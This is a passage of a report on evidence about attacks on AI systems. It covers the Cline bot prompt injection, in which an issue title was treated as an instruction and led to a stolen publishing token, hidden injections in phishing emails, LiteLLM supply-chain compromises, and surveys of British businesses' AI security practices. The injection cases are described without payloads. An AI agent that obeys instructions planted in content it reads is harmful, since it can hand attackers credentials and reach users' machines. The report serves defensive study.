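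Cline, a programming assistant, suffered a real attack. Its developers used an AI bot to sort users' problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* begins on 28 January 2026, when an account named "glthub-actions", easily mistaken for an official GitHub account, posted a report containing a prompt injection. The attacker soon closed the report, changed its title to "user error" and spent the next three days posting tests.

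The security researcher Adnan Khan had found the same weakness, but the developers ignored his emails. They fixed it about half an hour after he published his findings on 9 February, but by then it was too late. The attacker already had a token, a kind of password for software, for publishing new versions of Cline. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the attacker got the token because the bot treated a report's title as an instruction and carried it out.

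The attacker used the token to publish a false release on 17 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that this release differed from the previous one only in a command that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. Cline then published a corrected version and cancelled the token.

Cline's developers say, correctly, that they delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on, and these users had not agreed to install it. The attacker could just as easily have chosen a more harmful program. The case is strong evidence that prompt injection can do damage outside the laboratory, although the damage also depended on an ordinary mistake, which was failing to isolate a publishing token from a bot that read strangers' messages.

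Criminals have also begun to put hidden instructions in ordinary phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The finding does not show that any assistant followed the instructions.

### A compromised package

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. Akamai (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP stole a token from Trivy's developers by exploiting an automated process the developers had set up badly, then used the token to tamper with Trivy. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on their code, so the altered version could steal their PyPI token too.

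On 24 March, the attackers used that token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These collected passwords and keys from each computer and sent them to the attackers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first complaint came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took about as long again to block the package. Willison (2026) describes how Callum McMahon, one of the people who reported the package, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the code was malicious.

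The full extent of the theft emerged months later, in August, when TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that two security companies had found stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. Some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the attack. Attackers may not have used every stolen credential, so the number of organisations that suffered a further break-in could be much smaller.

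That month, Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP with a combined 14 offences (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The group had inserted malicious code into hundreds of free programs, according to Krebs (2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). Each theft of developers' credentials let the group tamper with more programs and steal more credentials. The group needed no knowledge of language models to do this.

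PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to ignore new versions for a set period, such as three days. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages, provided someone else noticed them first, but it also delays security fixes unless developers make an exception for them.

### Unprotected services

In September 2026, the security company Wiz published a study of about 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM servers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6 per cent either required no login or accepted the default master key, which an attacker can look up. The usual danger is "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at the victim's expense.

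Wiz investigated whether an intruder could do more, and found two flaws in LiteLLM's code. The first let anyone use a made-up token to open a session through the part of LiteLLM that connects agents to tools. Wiz confirmed that this worked on hundreds of servers. The second was in a feature that lets operators write their own safety filters. A logged-in intruder could use it to run any program with full control of the server, and then steal the credentials for the company's cloud account.

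This was a demonstration, with no confirmed victim. An operator can replace the default key but has to rely on LiteLLM's developers to fix the code. DSIT's list includes a comparable lapse that researchers found in 2020 at the face-recognition company Clearview AI. A badly configured server let anyone create an account and reach the company's private code, along with keys to 70,000 video samples.

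### An old key

LiteLLM's second compromise of the year started with a mistake in May. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's own account:

1. On 27 May, a developer accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file, but never cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter that system. It held a GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes to code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and gave access to everything.
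3. The intruder used it to steal more credentials, including tokens belonging to two engineers, and searched mainly for keys to AI services.
4. On 21 October, the intruder redirected the release process to a malicious copy of LiteLLM, started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Normally the approval had to come from a device in the company's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster.

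LiteLLM noticed after about an hour and 20 minutes. The copy on PyPI was unavailable 23 minutes later, but copies elsewhere stayed up for another hour because the staff who could remove them were asleep. The company removed almost everyone from its GitHub account and began replacing all its credentials.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

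The owner's token gave the agents far more access than their job required, and no one had to mislead a model to exploit it. The case also shows the limits of the repairs made after March, when LiteLLM adopted a PyPI system that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. This makes a stolen PyPI token less useful but does little against an intruder who controls the release process.

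### What the incident collections contain

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, arranged by the attacker's goal at each step and illustrated with case studies. Anyone can propose a case, and MITRE accepts exercises by researchers as well as real attacks. The titles in DSIT's table match those of ATLAS case studies, so the assessment's list appears to come largely from ATLAS. Finding the same 22 cases in both places would therefore not provide additional evidence.

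The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has a much wider scope. It collects reports of harm or near misses involving AI systems, whether or not anyone attacked the systems. It covers self-driving car crashes, for example, but may not include a flaw that a company fixes before it hurts anyone. Members of the public submit reports, usually news articles, and editors decide whether each describes a new incident or adds to one already listed.

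ATLAS is therefore the better source on how an attack works, and the AI Incident Database is better on the harm AI does in general, but neither is a complete record of attacks.

### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Incident reports can undercount attacks that are hard to notice. Suppose that in one year attackers shut down 100 chatbots and secretly copy 100 models. If half the chatbots' operators report the attack, but only two of the models' owners discover the copying and both report it, the public record will contain 50 shutdowns and 2 thefts, even though the attacks were equally common. An attack like ShadowLeak, which might leave no trace on the victim's computers, would be especially likely to go unrecorded.

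Calculating a rate also requires the number of systems at risk, and even well-documented cases lack a reliable count. For LiteLLM's March packages, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes, while Willison cites an analysis that found 46,996 in 46 minutes. The different periods explain most of the gap, but neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems can download the same package many times. The security companies estimate that the attack compromised 434,000 automated build processes. This is more than three times PyPI's download count, so the estimate probably covers more than LiteLLM installations.

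Researchers tend to examine popular products and ones they can obtain, which further distorts the record. Companies that sell security products also have a commercial reason to publicise what they find.

Early reports are also often wrong. LiteLLM's developers acknowledged that some of their updates during the October investigation were inaccurate or incomplete. A count of the March attack's victims made in April would have missed most of what became known in August.

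### Whether real attackers use sophisticated methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues used industry case studies to argue that attackers rarely need gradients or the other mathematics common in research papers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who computed gradients. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited them for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

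The newer cases fit that claim. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen tokens, and the Cline attacker wrote a misleading title. On DSIT's list, only the researchers used sophisticated methods. One team got past Proofpoint's email filter by building a copy of its model, and another did the same with online translation services. None of the five real attacks is known to have involved anything similar.

Real attackers do exploit weaknesses specific to AI. Tay's abusers exploited the way it learned from conversations, and the Cline attacker and the phishing gangs wrote instructions for a model to follow. Anthropic says the companies it accuses of copying Claude did so with millions of ordinary questions. Attackers seem willing to exploit a model's weaknesses when it takes only words or many accounts, so prompt injection and model extraction are more pressing for most operators than finely calculated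 changes to an image.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could disguise a file by trial and error instead. The absence of known gradient-based attacks is also weaker evidence that none have happened when the target is a malware detector rather than a chatbot. If a criminal used gradients to disguise a malicious file, the detector would pass it as harmless. Investigators who found the file later would see that the detector had missed it, but might not be able to tell how the criminal had chosen the changes.

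## Surveys and interviews with organisations

Incident reports cover only attacks that were noticed and disclosed. Surveys also reach organisations that have not been attacked, or believe they have not. They can show how many organisations have considered the security of their AI systems and what precautions they say they take. However, surveys also miss undetected attacks, and a manager who reports a precaution may not know whether it works. The answers mostly concern deployment and maintenance, because organisations buy AI more often than they build it.

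### The 2024 survey of British businesses

For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the market research company IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024. All were using AI or planned to. According to DSIT's technical report, IFF bought 21,000 records from a commercial database and asked each business it reached for the person responsible for cyber security. It completed 50 interviews in each of seven industry groups, such as manufacturing and finance.

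IFF asked the 239 businesses already using AI whether they had cyber security practices specifically for it, and the other 111 whether they would have them once their AI was in place:

| Answer | Using AI | Planning to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 50% |
| No | 47% | 25% |
| Don't know | 13% | 25% |

The 40 per cent probably includes some businesses with little protection. When IFF asked businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them, 29 per cent could not. The most common answer, from 27 per cent, was "firewalls for AI", which could mean a filter on a chatbot's messages or the firewall around the office network. A further answer, from 19 per cent, was making sure nobody shared personal data with third parties. That rule is sensible for staff using ChatGPT, but it does not stop an AI assistant from following instructions hidden in an email.

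The 47 per cent were not necessarily unprotected either. Of the businesses with no AI-specific practices and no plans for any, 10 per cent said their general cyber security covered AI. That is reasonable for ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords, but not for prompt injection. Another 14 per cent said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 14 per cent had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it.

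IFF also asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products. Thirty-nine per cent said no and 33 per cent were unsure. Only 11 per cent mentioned data protection and privacy, and 2 per cent mentioned protection against hacking.

Respondents who answered "no" to this question could be indifferent to security or could trust their suppliers. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the latest in an annual series on cyber security in general, suggests that trust is common, since 38 per cent of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. In either case, a supplier has less commercial incentive to improve its product's security if customers make no specific security requests.

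### How far the sample can be trusted

IFF called 10,924 businesses at least once and interviewed 3 per cent of them. The low rate is less of a concern because IFF never got a definite answer from most of the others, and 1,059 were ineligible because they had no interest in using AI. However, 486 businesses refused, more than the number that took part.

IFF interviewed more medium and large businesses than a random sample would contain so that it could report on them separately. It did not weight the answers to correct for this, and DSIT warns that the results do not represent British businesses as a whole.

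The businesses IFF interviewed were probably more careful about security than average. In the previous year, 59 per cent had carried out a risk assessment covering cyber security, compared with 29 per cent in the 2023 edition of the breaches survey. Businesses with fewer than ten employees made up 39 per cent of IFF's sample but about 81 per cent of British businesses, excluding sole traders. Only 31 per cent of the small firms already using AI had security practices for it. The share of all AI-using businesses in Britain with such practices in 2024 was therefore probably below 40 per cent.

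### Seven interviews

DSIT's 2024 risk assessment listed 32 vulnerabilities and also included interviews with organisations. Researchers invited 17 to take part and ended up with seven interviewees. Only one organisation had deployed an AI system of its own, and no client had a plan for responding to an incident involving AI.

A sample of seven organisations is too small to show how common such plans are. If one in five organisations had a plan, a random sample of seven would include none with a plan 21 per cent of the time. The sample was also not random, since the team drew on clients and experts.

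The lack of AI incident plans is plausible, however, because many organisations have no incident plan at all. In the latest breaches survey, 25 per cent of all businesses had a formal cyber incident response plan, compared with 76 per cent of large businesses. Interviews with a few large companies could therefore give a very different impression from interviews with a few small ones.

### More recent figures, and why they disagree

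The breaches survey is better evidence about British businesses in general. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and weighted the results by size, sector and region. The survey included questions about AI for the first time. Twenty-one per cent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4 per cent were adopting them and 6 per cent were actively considering it.

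Of these three groups together, 24 per cent had cyber security practices to manage the risks of AI, and 31 per cent had none and did not plan to introduce any. Another 38 per cent chose the answer that they "may" introduce practices within a year, according to DSIT's technical report on the breaches survey, although DSIT describes them as planning to do so. Charities gave similar answers, with 27 per cent reporting practices for AI.

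The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports much higher figures. It found that 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF Research, early 2024 | British businesses using AI, with too many large ones | Practices specifically for the AI they deploy | 40% |
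| Breaches survey, late 2025 | British businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Practices to manage the risks of using AI | 24% |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Organisations in many countries | A process for assessing AI tools before deployment | 64% |

The two British surveys do not show that businesses became less careful between 2024 and 2025, because they sampled different groups. Their questions are worded almost identically, but IFF asked only businesses already using AI. About a third of those who answered the later question had not finished adopting AI, and businesses have little reason to protect systems they do not have.

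If every business that answered yes in 2025 had already adopted AI, the rate among adopters would have been about 35 per cent (24 × 31 ÷ 21), the highest the published figures allow, apart from rounding. This is still below IFF's 40 per cent, but IFF's sample contained more large businesses. The two surveys therefore do not show whether practice improved, worsened or stayed the same.

The World Economic Forum's respondents were probably much larger organisations. The Forum describes employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, whereas about 97 per cent of British businesses, excluding sole traders, have fewer than 50. The Forum also asked a different question, since an organisation can assess a tool before buying it but have no practices for protecting it afterwards.

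The rise from 37 to 64 per cent suggests progress among such organisations, provided that the Forum surveyed a similar group in both years. But an organisation that has a process may not assess its tools thoroughly. Twenty-four per cent of organisations assessed a tool only once, while 40 per cent reviewed their tools periodically. A single assessment cannot detect a weakness that a supplier introduces later by updating the model.

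Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews, which can reveal misunderstandings that survey percentages don't show. One charity said it used "closed-source" AI so that its data would stay inside the organisation. But a closed-source model often runs on its developer's servers, while an organisation can run an open model on its own computers. The charity may have had a contract that protected its data, but keeping the source code closed does not protect it. A survey could have counted the charity's policy as a security practice.

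### Attacks that organisations know about

Surveys provide even less evidence about attacks than about precautions. IFF asked about breaches only in businesses that had paid somebody else to develop their AI, and there were only about 35 of these. Of them, 81 per cent had found no vulnerability and suffered no breach as a result of the AI service, 11 per cent had found a vulnerability but suffered no breach, and 4 per cent (one or two businesses) had suffered a breach.

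In the latest breaches survey, 43 per cent of businesses reported a cyber breach or attack in the previous year. This figure does not measure how many attacks involved AI systems, because the list that Ipsos read out included phishing, ransomware and unauthorised access to files, but no attack specific to AI. A business whose AI assistant had followed an injected instruction might have chosen "any other types" or reported only the resulting loss of data.

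DSIT also acknowledges that organisations can report only what they have detected, may give answers that flatter them, and may be less willing to take part after a serious incident. All three would make attacks look rarer than they are, especially hard-to-notice ones such as model extraction.

Researchers have asked practitioners about AI attacks more directly, but the main studies are now old. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks or respond to them. Most practitioners had yet to come to terms with such attacks, even though Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced some in the previous three years.

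*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and those that worried them. Their concerns included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and attempts to introduce bias into a model. Nothing the survey measured about an organisation predicted whether it had been exposed to threats. Organisations that had been exposed, or that expected to become targets, had more defences in place.

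That link is a problem if an organisation needs defences to notice an attack. An organisation that does not monitor its model will detect few attacks, and may conclude that it does not need monitoring. Grosse and colleagues also found that people who already knew about machine-learning security perceived threats differently. Someone who has never heard of data poisoning is likely to blame a poisoned model's mistakes on poor data. The number of reported attacks may therefore partly reflect how much the respondents know.

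Their larger study the following year, with 271 practitioners, is better evidence of how much access attackers have to real systems than of how often attacks occur. All three studies also predate the widespread use of agents, so they provide little evidence about prompt injection.

### Companies that sell AI security

Organisations that lack the skills to protect their AI can buy help, but few companies specialise in AI security. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) identified 66 firms offering security for AI systems in the UK. Of these, 14 offered nothing else and 52 were general cyber security firms. The count excludes firms that only use AI to improve ordinary security products.

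A government study in 2026 counted 111 firms, an increase of 68 per cent. The market probably did grow, but the count is uncertain because the market's boundaries are unclear. For the 2025 count, researchers used language models to help classify companies from their website text. A general security firm that adds a page about AI may look like a new supplier even if it has few staff who can do the work.

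The research company Pye Tait surveyed 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Ninety-two per cent had heard of the government's AI Code of Practice, but only 48 per cent knew it in detail. Half referred to the Code or the related European standard when creating or selling their services.

These figures describe sellers, who have good reason to know about rules that might bring them customers. Buyers probably know much less. Pye Tait found that 81 per cent of software security providers had heard of a separate government code on software security, while only 22 per cent of businesses in the breaches survey recognised it. The comparison is fairly sound because both groups were given the code's name, but it concerns software in general rather than AI.

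Providers most often offered penetration testing, in which a customer pays experts to attack its system and report the weaknesses. Services for AI were less standardised than those for other software, and services for retiring a system were particularly limited or experimental. However, the survey gives little information about how the later phases differ, because Pye Tait asked about deployment, maintenance and end of life together to keep the questionnaire short. Pye Tait also showed providers only brief summaries of the Code's principles, so a firm could truthfully say that it helped with secure deployment without covering every requirement under that heading.

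Around half of the security firms said that clients with little interest in their services thought their existing measures were enough, or underestimated the likelihood or effects of a breach. These firms have a commercial interest in saying so, but IFF heard some of the same reasons from businesses themselves. Seventy per cent of AI security providers said greater demand from clients would encourage them to offer more services, and 51 per cent said legislation would.
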